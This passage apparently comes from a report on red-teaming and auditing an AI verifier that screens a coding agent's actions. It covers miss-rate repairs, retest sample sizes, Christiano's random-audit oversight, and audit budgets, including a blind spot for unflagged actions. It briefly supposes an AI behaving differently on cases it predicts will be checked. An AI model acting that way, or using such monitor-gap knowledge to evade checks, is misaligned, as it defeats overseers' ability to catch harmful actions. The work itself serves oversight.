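Companies with a verifier already in use can search for its errors, fix them and test again. Apollo Research and Anthropic did this with auto mode in the two-week exercise that lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7% across the shared and held-back cases combined. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the exercise a pilot, meant to develop a method for testing such monitors. Anthropic made the fixes mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

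On the held-back cases, the repairs removed about half of the old misses but lost about 2% of the old catches. If every round of repairs had these effects, a miss rate of m would become

0.5 · m + 0.02 · (1 − m).

Starting from 12%, the miss rate would fall to 7.8%, 5.7% and 4.7% over three rounds. It would never fall below 3.8%, because at that rate each round would break as many catches as it repaired misses. Real rounds will differ, but the calculation shows why a retest has to include cases that the verifier used to catch. The retest needs 149 of these cases to have a 95% chance of detecting that the verifier now misses 2% of them.

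Rerunning old cases takes no new judgments, since people have already labelled them. But a held-back set is no longer a fair test once the builder has used its results to make repairs. Each round of repairs therefore needs new harmful examples, at least 59 if the builder wants to show a miss rate below 5% by the zero-miss rule.

### Auditing a random sample

Deliberate searches find only what testers think to look for. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, proposed a more general safeguard in the Arbital essay *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. After the system makes a decision, a random draw determines whether a person judges it, and the system continues to train on these judgments. As long as the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave differently on the cases that people will check. The training data also keep up with changes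 in the agent because they are always a random sample of its current work.

Christiano thought that less demanding measures would usually be enough, and was more interested in whether a robust solution existed. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, he points out that a set of labelled photographs can train any number of image classifiers, while judgments of a system's own behaviour are largely specific to that system. A new system behaves differently and encounters different situations, so people have to judge again, perhaps several times during a single training run. He considered this repeated judging a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI. To reduce it, he suggested active learning, better use of unlabelled data, and a model that learns to predict people's ratings.

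A random audit of allowed actions comes too late to prevent the harm it finds, but it can show that the verifier is getting worse. How many actions must people judge each month to notice that the harmful share has doubled? Let q be the usual share of harmful actions among those the verifier allows. An audit of n actions then finds n · q harmful ones on average, with a typical variation of √(n · q). If the average is 9, the variation is 3, and after a doubling the average is 18. An alarm at 15 or more has a 4% chance of going off in an ordinary month, or about once in two years, and a 79% chance of going off in a month when the share has doubled. This gives the rule

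judgments per month = 9 / q.

A tenfold increase is much easier to detect. It takes only a sample that would contain an average of 0.3 harmful actions at the original rate, with an alarm at the second harmful action. The false alarm rate is again 4%, and the chance of detecting the increase is 80%. The table applies both rules to the coding agent. The last two rows use auto mode's error rates at the assumed base rate, and the final row covers only actions that auto mode's first stage flagged and its second stage allowed.

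| Actions audited | Usual harmful share | Judgments to detect a doubling | Hours | Judgments to detect a tenfold rise | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed actions, 5% miss rate | 1 in 20,000 | 180,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 50 |
| All allowed actions, 17% miss rate | 1 in 5,900 | 53,000 | 440 | 1,800 | 15 |
| Flagged, then allowed | 1 in 810 | 7,300 | 61 | 240 | 2 |

A better verifier is harder to monitor because its misses are rarer. When the miss rate is 5%, noticing that it has doubled would take about nine people working full-time. Auditing only the actions flagged by the first stage takes one person less than two weeks a month, but it would not reveal an increase in unflagged harmful actions. A sensible compromise is to watch for a doubling of misses among flagged actions and a tenfold rise among all others.

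The rule works only if the builder already knows q. If the builder can compare only with last month's audit, chance affects both results, so each audit has to be about twice as large. Reviewers also make mistakes. In an audit of 180,000 actions, a reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 produces 180 false reports alongside the nine real ones. Having two more people check every flagged action takes only about three hours.

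The builder can detect some changes without any human judgments. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, according to Anthropic. A sudden change in that share would suggest that the agent or its tasks had changed, though it wouldn't show whether the verifier was missing more actions it should block. The builder could then run the next audit early. The builder also knows about many changes in advance, such as the installation of a new language model. A larger audit in the week after such a change is likely to reveal more than the same number of judgments spread evenly over the year.
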